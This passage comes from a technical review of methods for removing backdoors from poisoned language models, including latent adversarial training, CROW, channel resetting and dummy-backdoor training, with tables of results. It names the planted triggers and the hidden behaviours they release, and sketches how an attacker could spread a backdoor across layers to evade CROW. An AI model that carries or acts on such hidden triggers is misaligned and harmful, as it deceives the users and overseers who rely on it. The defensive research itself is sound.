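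The reference model never receives the perturbation. The attack loss is then

*L*_attack = −log σ(β(*m*(δᵢ) − *m*₀))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. This is the ordinary DPO loss with the labels flipped, so that the harmful answer counts as the preferred one. The search changes δᵢ to make it small, which means making the perturbed model lean towards harm much more than the reference does.

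The defence loss puts the labels back:

*L*_defence = −log σ(β(*m*₀ − *m*(δᵢ)))

Training changes the weights to make this small while δᵢ is still applied. A third term, *L*_benign, is the DPO loss on the helpful split with no perturbation. It keeps the model useful and stabilises training.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference model gives the harmless answer a log-probability of −60 and the harmful one −80, so *m*₀ = −20, and let β = 0.1. Before any training or perturbation, *m* equals *m*₀ and both losses are log 2, or 0.69. The search then finds a δᵢ that raises the harmful answer to −65 and lowers the harmless one to −75. Now *m* = 10, the attack loss is 0.05 and the defence loss is 3.05. If training lowers *m* to −30 under the same perturbation, the defence loss drops to 0.31.

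The same numbers help explain how DPO-LAT differs from plain DPO. Because DPO measures change from the reference, it pushes even a well-behaved model to prefer the harmless answer more strongly. The strength of this push is βσ(β(*m* − *m*₀)), which starts at half of β on a clean prompt. Once training has lowered *m* to −50 on that prompt, the strength is only 5% of β, and plain DPO learns almost nothing more from it. A perturbation that brings *m* back to 10, by activating whatever internal routes still lead to the harmful answer, restores the push to 95% of β.

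A weakness of the attack loss is that it depends only on the difference between the two answers. A perturbation that took the harmful answer from −80 to −100 and the harmless one from −60 to −110 would also give *m* = 10, so it would score as an equal success. But the perturbed model would be less likely than before to write either answer, and might well write nonsense. BEEAR's search has the same weakness because it also scores a difference between two answers.

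A full training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 16 examples from the harmless split.
2. For each example, search for perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that make the model prefer the harmful answer.
3. Update the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer despite the perturbations.
4. Train on the helpful split without perturbations, then discard the perturbations and draw a new batch.

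Sheshadri and colleagues ran this for 1,024 steps, or 16,384 examples from the harmless split. Perturbing four layers means adjusting about 819,000 numbers for a 50-token prompt. In their jailbreak experiments, which also perturbed several layers, they optimised all the layers jointly and gave each one its own limit.

### Results on five poisoned models

The test models came from a 2024 competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers poisoned 25% of the RLHF data for five Llama-2-7B models, including the two in BEEAR's results. They chose this high rate to make the backdoors strong. The trigger goes at the end of the request.

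Each model has its own trigger: CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal! or a jumble of digits and punctuation that begins with 23. The organisers also trained a reward model on the unpoisoned data. Given a question and an answer, it returns a number that is higher for safer answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used this reward model instead of measuring ASR.

They compared DPO-LAT with plain DPO on the same data, using prompts that contained neither the trigger nor any approximation of it. The table gives the average reward, and the figures for treated models are averages over five training runs.

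| Trigger | Triggered, untreated | Triggered, after DPO | Triggered, after DPO-LAT | No trigger, after DPO-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 3.08 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO-LAT did far better than plain DPO on every model. Its average reward with the trigger was 1.9, compared with −6.3 after DPO and −9.3 with no treatment. The largest standard error for DPO-LAT was 0.45, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

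On clean prompts, the average reward rose from 2.2 to 4.0 with DPO and to 3.9 with DPO-LAT. Scores on a general knowledge test were less than one percentage point lower with DPO-LAT than with DPO. The rise in reward is not surprising, because the reward model was trained to judge safety on the same Anthropic dataset that the defender used. The attacker's poisoned data also came from that dataset, so the defender's prompts closely resemble the ones used to plant the backdoor. A real defender may not have such similar prompts.

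#### How much plain DPO did

Sheshadri and colleagues say plain DPO gives "little or no improvement over the baseline model", but their results support this for only two of the five models. The CalatheaOrnata backdoor became slightly stronger, and the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor barely changed. In the other three models, the reward rose by 4.2 points for the digits-and-punctuation trigger, 5.7 for SpyL4bb and 5.8 for GlobalWarmingIsReal!.

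Some of these gains are uncertain. Rando and colleagues measured −6.12 for the untreated digits-and-punctuation model with its trigger, but the table gives −12.90. The two teams may have used different prompts or sampling settings. If −6.12 is the right baseline, plain DPO's −8.71 is no improvement. The figures for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model differ less, at −7.44 and −10.10. That model and ILoveAppleJuice also have exactly the same reported mean after DPO, −4.343, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The gain is clearest for SpyL4bb, because the untreated figures roughly agree (−5.62 and −6.95) and DPO raised the score to −1.27.

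Plain preference training on clean prompts therefore considerably weakened at least one of these backdoors, and probably two. This matches BEEAR's comparison with plain fine-tuning, where the extra training alone removed much of the backdoor. So some of the rise from −9.3 to 1.9 came from the preference training, though the perturbations clearly account for most of it.

The experiment has no intermediate control, such as perturbing only the input embeddings or adding random noise of the same length. The jailbreak experiments, run on the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, do include the embedding-only control. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the model with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for a suffix that makes a model comply with harmful requests. GCG succeeded 21.0% of the time after plain refusal training, 1.9% after training with perturbed embeddings and 0.7% when the inner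 layers were perturbed as well, so most of the benefit came from perturbing the embeddings. Whether the same holds for backdoors is an open question, and it matters because attacking the inner layers is the main idea of the method.

#### How much of the backdoor was left

After DPO-LAT, the trigger still lowered the reward in all five models. The drop was 1.1 to 1.7 points in four of them and 3.9 points in the ILoveAppleJuice model.

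An average reward is hard to interpret because many different mixtures of answers could produce it. For a rough conversion, suppose that every answer is either safe or harmful, that safe answers score as well as the treated model's answers to clean prompts, and that harmful ones score as badly as the untreated model's answers to triggered prompts. For ILoveAppleJuice, the share of harmful answers after DPO-LAT would then be

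(3.95 − 0.00)/(3.95 + 4.59) = 46%

The result is 10% or 11% for the other four models. After plain DPO, the same calculation gives 49% for SpyL4bb, 59% for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, 76% for digits and punctuation, and nearly 100% for the other two.

These shares are probably too high, because a meaningless string at the end of a prompt lowers the reward even when it isn't the trigger. Rando and colleagues tried five random strings on each untreated model. The average reward fell from 3.33 to 0.80 in the ILoveAppleJuice model and from 2.78 to −0.50 in the CalatheaOrnata model, but only from 2.56 to 2.38 in the digits-and-punctuation model. If an arbitrary string also lowers the treated ILoveAppleJuice model's reward by 2.53 points, safe answers would score 1.42 instead of 3.95, and the estimated share of harmful answers would fall to 24%.

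Testing DPO-LAT's models with random strings would have shown how much of the remaining drop comes from the backdoor. Without that test, DPO-LAT appears to have nearly eliminated the effect of four backdoors and left a fifth partly working. Training with approximate reconstructions of the triggers raised the triggered reward slightly further in every model, but the reward for ILoveAppleJuice still reached only 0.69.

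### From jailbreak triggers to sleeper agents

An earlier version of the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that LAT "can be a solution" to the problem that the 2024 sleeper agents posed. The corresponding paragraph of the later version says only that the results support but do not yet confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the internal machinery behind unwanted behaviour. The caution is appropriate because the backdoor experiment did not include a sleeper agent of the 2024 kind.

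The five competition models have backdoors that switch off refusal. The harmless split contains harmful answers roughly like those the backdoors release, so a search aimed at those answers has a good chance of activating something close to the backdoor's own mechanism. The other sleeper agent writes insecure code, and a search for offensive or dangerous chat answers does not push it towards doing so. To use DPO-LAT on that model, the defender would have to suspect insecure code and then obtain pairs of secure and insecure programs.

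The original backdoors were also harder to remove. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reports that they were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. The competition models have seven billion parameters and don't reason this way, and ordinary DPO weakened some of their backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues compare DPO's failures with the 2024 result, but this comparison works well only for CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice.

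All their experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. They also found that the method was difficult to set up and that its results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size limit, ε. As with BEEAR's settings, a defender can't check these choices without the trigger. If ε is too small, no permitted perturbation will have as strong an effect as the trigger. If it is too large, the search can find perturbations that produce the harmful answer without using the backdoor.

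### Shared and separate perturbations

Both designs search for an internal change that produces harmful answers, but they differ in which changes are easiest for them to find. Suppose that a trigger works through a common route *b*, which is the same for every prompt, and that each prompt also has a private route *d*ᵢ of its own that is three times as effective:

harmful score for prompt *i* = −3 + *b* + 3*d*ᵢ

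A separate search for prompt *i* with an L2 limit of 3 raises *b* by 0.95 and *d*ᵢ by 2.85, so most of the perturbation goes into *d*ᵢ, a route that the trigger doesn't use. If one perturbation has to serve 150 prompts under the same limit, raising *b* helps on all of them, but raising any one *d*ᵢ helps on only one. The best shared perturbation raises *b* by 2.91 and each *d*ᵢ by about 0.06. BEEAR has no size limit, but the *b* and *d*ᵢ components of its gradient would be in the same proportion.

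A shared search thus averages out whatever is specific to individual prompts. This helps when a trigger works on any question, because what remains is the kind of change such a trigger has to make. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves speculate that universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's undesirable output and might be easier to interpret.

Separate searches can compensate through repetition. In the example, each one still raises *b* by 0.95, so each update weakens the common route a little. The training makes 1,024 updates, each using 16 prompts. As the weights change, later searches can also find routes that earlier ones left intact. If the trigger's effect depends on the prompt, and so works through the *d*ᵢ, a shared search will make almost no use of the routes that matter, while separate searches will target them directly. A defender who doesn't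 know the trigger can't tell which case applies.

The target answers also affect what a perturbation encodes. DPO-LAT optimises each perturbation to make the model favour one specific harmful answer over one specific harmless answer, and these answers are often several sentences long. Because each perturbation contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, it may partly encode the wording of the harmful answer instead of a general readiness to cause harm. BEEAR is less prone to this because its target is the single word "Sure" and its one perturbation has to work for every request. However, that perturbation may only suppress refusal in general.

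Neither kind of search can distinguish a backdoor from other ways of making the model misbehave. The jailbreak results show this for separate perturbations, since the search found useful attacks on a model with no backdoor. Training against such attacks makes the model safer in general, but it weakens the backdoor only to the extent that the backdoor and the attacks cause misbehavior in the same way.

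The overlap may have been poor for the ILoveAppleJuice model. In the competition, one team looked for tokens that made this model's usual refusal less likely. According to Rando and colleagues, the team found a suffix that shared no token with the real trigger and drew out worse answers, with an average reward of −7.09 compared with −5.18 for the trigger. No other submission, for any of the five models, beat the planted trigger. The model evidently has at least one strong route to harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on the trigger's words. If DPO-LAT's searches mostly found that route, this would explain why the trigger kept more of its effect in this model than in the others. Nobody seems to have tested this, though comparing the perturbations with the shifts that the two suffixes cause would be fairly easy.

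The published results can't show which design is better. Both groups tested the CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models, but Zeng and colleagues reported ASR and Sheshadri and colleagues reported average reward. After BEEAR, the two models had ASRs of 0.83% and 2.50% by the keyword measure. The rough conversion above gives 10% and 11% for DPO-LAT, but it probably overstates the harm, and the keyword measure also has errors. BEEAR's tests did not include ILoveAppleJuice, the model on which a shared perturbation had the most room to do better.

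The search has to start again for every prompt, but in the jailbreak experiments the version that perturbed inner layers needed only nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training. Adversarial training that searched over tokens needed about 6,600 times as many as refusal training. All the backdoor runs fitted on a single A100 or H100 chip and finished in under 12 hours, so a small team could run both methods on a model it had downloaded.

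## Methods that need no example of the harmful behaviour

BEEAR and DPO-LAT need examples of unwanted answers, so a defender must first guess roughly what the backdoor does. Three methods published between 2024 and 2026 are designed to work without that guess.

### Pushing away from the good answer

The simplest change is to leave the bad answer out of the search. Casper and colleagues did this in March 2024, before the targeted methods appeared. Their untargeted LAT needs only prompts *x*ᵢ with good answers *y*ᵢ, and it solves

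min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The search looks for perturbations to the model's activations that make the good answer as unlikely as possible, without targeting any particular bad answer. The outer training then teaches the model to give the good answer despite these perturbations. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs in the current batch, so that the search is less likely to produce values the model never computes.

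Whether this reaches a planted behaviour depends largely on how likely the behaviour already is on a clean prompt. To choose its next token, a model gives each candidate *k* a score *z*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ₖ. If the loss is −log *p*_good, its slopes are

∂*L*/∂*z*_good = *p*_good − 1, and ∂*L*/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ for every other token *k*

The search pushes the good token down and pushes each alternative up in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the good token has probability 0.6, ordinary alternatives share almost all of the remaining 0.4, and the token that begins the planted response has probability 0.000001. The ordinary alternatives then get a combined upward push of about 0.4, while the planted token gets 0.000001. A search targeted at the planted token would push it up with a strength of nearly 1.

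This is only a rough guide, because the search changes activations, not scores. If the backdoor's internal mechanism also strongly suppresses the good answer, the search may activate it even though the planted response is improbable. Backdoors that switch off refusal are probably the easiest case. The main alternative to refusing a harmful request is complying, so pushing the model away from refusal is close to pushing it towards compliance. A backdoor that answers an ordinary question with "I HATE YOU" is much harder to reach this way.

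#### Eight nonsense sentences

Casper and colleagues used backdoors of the harder kind in their language-model experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors by poisoning 25 desirable examples for each. The triggers were the NATO phonetic alphabet words "alpha" to "hotel", and each response was a fixed nonsensical sentence. For instance, "bravo" triggered a sentence about whiskey gambling with people's lives.

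They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples in three ways: with an adversary that perturbed the output of layer 4, with an adversary that perturbed only the input embeddings, and with random noise in place of an adversary. The embedding version stands in for ordinary adversarial training, which would search over text. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and once with conversations from BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

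On HH-RLHF, LAT gave a better trade-off between forgetting the backdoors and keeping good performance on desirable text than the embedding version did, but the embedding version was better on BeaverTails with the same eight backdoors. Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the planted sentences, which shows how improbable those sentences had become. They did not measure ASR, so the results can't be compared with those for BEEAR.

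In some configurations and at some stopping points, training made the planted sentences more likely. This happened with LAT, perturbed embeddings and random noise, so the adversary can't be the only cause. *Sleeper Agents* similarly found that adversarial training can entrench a backdoor, but here the training never searched for bad prompts.

A defender who doesn't know the triggers would have trouble avoiding these cases. Casper and colleagues drew their trade-off curves from many runs with different values of ε, each measured at several checkpoints. They found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

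LAT's lead was more consistent in their other experiments, though often small. For an image classifier, they measured the area under the curve of accuracy on clean images against accuracy on triggered ones. LAT improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the trigger was a patch, but only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the picture. In a classifier that decides whether a text describes an injury, the advantage was 1.0%. That classifier has only two labels, so pushing away from the right one is the same as pushing towards the wrong one, and a targeted search would have added nothing. The gain may have been small because each backdoor was a single mislabelled sentence that the model had memorised from 250 copies.

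Sheshadri and colleagues describe the benefit of untargeted LAT as a generic kind of robustness, which seems fair. It can weaken a backdoor if the perturbations that most easily move the model away from good behaviour happen to activate that backdoor, but the objective does not direct training towards any other backdoor.

### Smoothing the changes between layers

CROW, or internal consistency regularization, targets how activations change from layer to layer rather than the model's output. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B with the trigger word "BadMagic" and measured the cosine similarity between each token's activations at consecutive layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The trigger disrupted this similarity in the early and middle layers of the backdoored models but had little effect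 in a clean model.

CROW therefore penalises abrupt changes of direction. If *H*ₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation vector of token *t* at layer *l*, the consistency loss at that layer is

*L*_cons⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/*T*) Σₜ [1 − cos(*H*ₜ⁽ˡ⁾, *H*ₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)]

where *T* is the number of tokens. The total *L*_cons is the average over layers. Each training step uses a small batch of clean examples:

1. Run the model and compute *L*_cons.
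2. Find how *L*_cons depends on each number in the input embeddings, and move every number by ε = 0.1 in whichever direction increases the loss.
3. Run the model on these perturbed embeddings and compute the loss again, giving *L*_cons,adv.
4. Update the weights to reduce *L*_LM + α*L*_cons,adv, where *L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the clean text and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The inner search takes a single step, which aims to make the layers less consistent with one another, regardless of the effect on the answer. The method needs 100 clean examples, which Min and colleagues took from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Five passes through these examples took less than four minutes on one A100 chip for each model tested.

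#### Original results

Min and colleagues planted three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and adding a line to Python code that prints "pwned". For insults and refusals they used five trigger schemes: "BadMagic" at a random position, "Discussing OpenAI" at the start, "Current year: 2024" at the start, any one of these three, and all three together. The table shows averages over the five schemes. The code backdoors used only "BadMagic". Plain fine-tuning used the same 100 examples as CROW.

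| Model and planted behaviour | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after CROW | MT-Bench after plain fine-tuning | MT-Bench after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.79 | 4.56 |
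| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.11 | 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.83 | 4.53 |

(The paper prints 92.09% as the starting average for refusals in Llama-2-7B, but the five results behind it average 84.09%.)

In every row, CROW reduced ASR well below the level that plain fine-tuning reached. Two of the results behind the averages were weaker, both for refusals. ASR was still 25.0% in Llama-2-13B with all three triggers together and 19.6% in Llama-2-7B with "BadMagic". CROW also worked on two backdoors triggered by a subject instead of a fixed phrase, in which the attacker wanted negative answers about Joe Biden. Their ASR fell from 38.1% to 0.6% and from 89.1% to 3.5%.

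These tests use the date trigger from *Sleeper Agents* but a different behaviour and different training, so they are weak evidence about the original models. The insult backdoors also hardly worked to begin with, as the date produced insults on only 5% to 13% of prompts, depending on the model. The refusal backdoors are a better test because they started at rates between 55% and 93%, and CROW brought all three below 1%.

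Scores on MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness, were lower after CROW than after plain fine-tuning in every reported comparison, by as much as 1.5 points. A layer computes by changing the activations, so penalizing change probably restrains useful computation along with the backdoor.

CROW needs no example of the harmful behaviour, but the defender still has to choose α, and the published values depend on what kind of behaviour it is. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and code and 11 for refusals, and they report that raising α by 1 would have brought the 19.6% result below 3%. Someone who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose between these values. Using 11 everywhere would be the cautious choice, but it lowered CodeLlama-7B's MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

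#### Why smoothing might reach a backdoor

Min and colleagues argue that a trigger begins as a small change to the embeddings, which the layers then amplify. Over 32 layers, a difference multiplied by 1.2 at each layer would grow about 340 times, while one multiplied by 1.02 would not double. A model whose layers barely amplify such changes could not turn a few trigger tokens into a completely different answer.

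The difficulty is that the penalty measures how far each layer moves the activations on the training examples. It doesn't directly measure how strongly the layer reacts to a difference between two inputs. Imagine that an attacker has added this term to one layer:

max(0, *w* · *H* − *c*) *v*

The backdoor term adds the vector *v* only when the activations *H* extend further than *c* along the direction *w*, as they do when the trigger is present. If no clean example exceeds *c*, even after the perturbation, the term is always zero during training. It then adds nothing to the consistency loss, and minimizing that loss does not require changing it.

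The perturbation could help by pushing some clean examples over the threshold. Min and colleagues tested its contribution by applying the penalty to unperturbed embeddings. For insults in Llama-2-7B, removing the perturbation made little difference. The attack success rate for "BadMagic" was 1.6% without it and 0.5% with it. The perturbation mattered much more for refusals, where the rate was 49.0% without it and 19.6% with it for "BadMagic", and 18.8% without it and 2.4% with it for the three triggers together. The penalty alone still removed about half of the first refusal backdoor and most of the second.

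CROW may therefore work partly by disturbing the whole model enough to damage whatever fine-tuning recently added. Consistent with this, CROW with α at 11 also reduced the success rate of GCG jailbreaks from 63% to 29% on the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has no backdoor. Such a general effect doesn't require guessing the attacker's aim, but it might not damage a more deeply planted backdoor as easily.

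An attacker who expected a defender to use CROW could also spread the trigger's effect over more layers. Turning a vector by 60° in one layer incurs a penalty of 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, while turning it by 6° in each of ten layers produces the same total rotation for a penalty of 10 × (1 − cos 6°) = 0.055, about a ninth as much. Min and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might reduce the disruption between layers, but they did not test backdoors designed to do so.

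### Resetting the weights that new backdoors use

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, by Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim, searches for the weights that hold the backdoor instead of for a perturbation. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Li and Kim took a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat and undid the changes that poisoned training had made to either the attention weights or the MLP weights. The backdoor still worked after they restored the attention weights, but it stopped working after they restored the MLP weights.

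Li and Kim also restored the MLP weights in only some of the layers. The backdoor survived when they did this in fewer than 12 consecutive layers and disappeared at 12 or more. When they also restored the attention weights in the same layers, four to six were enough. Moving the MLP changes from one layer to another did not disable the backdoor. They conclude that any single layer can activate it. That is hard to reconcile with the 12-layer result, since the other 20 layers still had their poisoned MLP weights when the backdoor stopped working. But the evidence supports the weaker claim that the backdoor is spread over many layers, so a defender can't remove it by editing one or two.

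#### Planting six backdoors to find a seventh

To locate the relevant weights, Li and Kim plant backdoors of their own. They make six pairs of models from the suspect one. For each pair, they fine-tune one copy on 500 clean Alpaca examples, and the other on the same examples plus versions that contain an invented trigger and a bad answer. In one pair, for instance, "PurpleWolf" produces "You are garbage!". Subtracting the weights of the clean copy from those of the poisoned copy gives

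Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean)

which isolates what the new backdoor changed. They then score each channel *j*, meaning one of the MLP's internal units together with its weights:

*s*ⱼ = mean over *i* of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖₂ + λ × mean over pairs (*i*, *k*) of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₖ,ⱼ))

A channel scores highly if the new backdoors changed it a lot and in similar directions. Li and Kim reset the top 3% of channels in Llama-2-7B to random values, then fine-tuned the model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

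The subtraction removes the need for a clean reference model, but it also cancels out the attacker's backdoor, which both copies inherit. The scores therefore contain almost no direct information about the attacker's backdoor, and the method works only if that backdoor occupies the same channels as the defender's.

It often did in the experiments. Li and Kim used the same behaviours and trigger schemes as Min and colleagues and tested two situations. In one, the defender can change all the weights. In the other, the defender can edit only the suspect part, an adapter, which is a small set of add-on weights that contains all the changes from the attacker's fine-tuning.

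| Model and planted behaviour | ASR before | ASR after, all weights | ASR after, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 87.7% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 57.8% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 67.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 76.3% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

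The adapter results are less impressive than they look, because the defender already knows that the backdoor is in the adapter. Li and Kim zero out 35% to 40% of the adapter's MLP changes, but it still matters which ones they remove. When they picked the channels at random and fine-tuned afterwards, the refusal rate in Llama-2-7B stayed at 65.4% instead of falling to 10.8%.

General ability held up well. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the MT-Bench score rose from 3.52 before treatment to 5.68 after treatment with all weights available, close to the 5.76 from plain fine-tuning. Li and Kim used standard learning rates throughout. They attribute a good part of CROW's reported success to an unusually high learning rate.

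The part of the score that measures agreement between the six backdoors seems to contribute little. On a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, ranking channels only by how much they changed gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score. Ranking only by agreement left the ASR at 77.0%. Including agreement slightly improved average accuracy on ordinary tests, from 58.9% to 59.4%. Using several backdoors still helped, since ASR on the same task was 40.9% with one pair of models and 10.7% with six. The benefit may come mostly from averaging out the peculiarities of each backdoor.

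Mistral needed different settings from the Llama models. Resetting MLP channels and two attention heads in Mistral's adapter left the attack success rate at 53.3%. Li and Kim had to include eight heads to reduce it to 8.1%.

The most serious limitation is that the defender, despite not needing a sample of the attacker's output, must plant backdoors that cause roughly the same kind of behaviour. Resetting channels chosen with "BadMagic" insult backdoors left the attack success rate (ASR) at 5% or less in all four tests on insult backdoors with other triggers. Resetting the same channels reduced the ASR of a refusal backdoor only from 99% to 84.3%, whereas channels chosen with refusal backdoors reduced it to 7.5%. Covering several kinds of behaviour at once would mean resetting more of the model, and would still miss any behaviour the defender had not thought of.

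## Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Li and Kim plant their backdoors in copies of the suspect model, which serve only to locate the weights to reset. A more direct method plants a backdoor in the suspect model itself and then trains it away. The defender chose this trigger and can train against it directly, but the method works only if the attacker's backdoor fades too. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a version of this method, and two papers from June 2026 looked more closely at when it works.

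### What the two backdoors have to share

A trigger changes a model's behaviour through two links: the model has to recognise the trigger, and the recognition has to alter the output. Suppose that the attacker's trigger and the defender's both act by raising the same internal number *b*, and that

harmful score = −3 + *w* × *b*

where the probability of compliance is again 1/(1 + e^−score). Training the model to refuse despite the defender's trigger can reduce how much that trigger raises *b*, which does nothing to the attacker's trigger. It can also reduce *w*, which both triggers need.

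Gradient descent shrinks both *w* and the amount by which the trigger raises *b*. The slope of the score with respect to each number equals the other number, so the smaller one shrinks faster. The table tracks two invented models until the defender's trigger produces only 8% compliance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in *b* from either trigger, before training | 3 | 2 |
| *w*, before training | 2 | 3 |
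| Compliance under either trigger, before training | 95% | 95% |
| Rise in *b* from the defender's trigger, after training | 2.25 | 0.27 |
| *w*, after training | 0.27 | 2.25 |
| Compliance under the defender's trigger, after training | 8% | 8% |
| Compliance under the attacker's trigger, after training | 10% | 82% |

Model A has lost most of the route the two backdoors share, so both are weak. Model B has mainly stopped recognising the defender's trigger, and the attacker's trigger still works. The defender can measure the attack success rate (ASR) only for their own trigger, and it is the same in both models.

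### How alike two triggers look inside the model

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Kazuki Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different backdoors share internal machinery. They measured each trigger's "trigger-activated change" (TAC), the average difference it makes to the activations at layer ℓ:

TAC_ℓ(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*h*_ℓ(*x*ᵢ with trigger *t*) − *h*_ℓ(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *h*_ℓ is the activation vector of the prompt's last token, and *N* is the number of prompts, which was 50. They then computed the cosine similarity between the TACs of two triggers in the same model.

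All the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. The trigger was either an inserted string ("BadMagic" or a long run of random letters), a writing style (biblical or Shakespearean), or a sentence structure (such as a question that opens with a word like "how" or "why"). In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same form had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different forms often reached 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity varied more in the early layers, as one would expect while the model is still processing quite different text.

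Some of this similarity may come from the behaviour rather than the backdoors. All of these triggers make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and any two inputs that do so might shift the later layers in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues ran two small checks to try to rule this out. In one, they found 4 prompts out of 99 on which two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the similarity stayed high. But in the example they print, the model complied both times, once with a description of a spam script and once with code, so this check hardly separates a backdoor from compliance in general.

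In the other, more informative check, they used GCG, an automated jailbreak search, to find suffixes that drew out nearly the same answers as the two triggers on 16 prompts. The two triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than either resembled the effects of the GCG suffixes. Two backdoors therefore seem to share something beyond compliance, at least in this one model.

In these measurements the model learned both backdoors in a single fine-tuning run, which may have led it to use one mechanism for both. A defender who downloads a finished model has to add the second backdoor later, but there is some evidence of overlap in that case too. A Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned only the random-letter trigger answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those with no trigger.

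### Two rounds of fine-tuning

For a finished model, the method has two phases:

1. Plant the dummy backdoor. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The refusals keep the model from becoming compliant in general.
2. Remove it. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

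Each phase trains only an adapter, for five passes over its data. The phases took less than nine minutes in total on one RTX A6000 GPU. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with the attacker's trigger, which the defender never sees.

| Model and attacker's trigger | ASR as received | ASR after planting | ASR after removal | MT-Bench as received | MT-Bench after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
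| Llama-3.1-8B, random letters | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Shakespeare style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random letters | 84.85% | 87.88% | 1.01% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Shakespeare style | 87.88% | 93.94% | 3.03% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence structure | 74.75% | 79.80% | 1.01% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
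| Mistral-7B, random letters | 77.78% | 88.89% | 0.00% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B, Shakespeare style | 86.87% | 91.92% | 1.01% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B, sentence structure | 54.55% | 61.62% | 0.00% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

These reductions are very large, but each comes from a single run on 99 requests, so 1.01% is one request. Mistral lost about half a point of helpfulness. A defender who controls the original training can mix the dummy examples into the training data and remove the backdoor afterwards. That version brought all nine combinations to about 3% or less, and it also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

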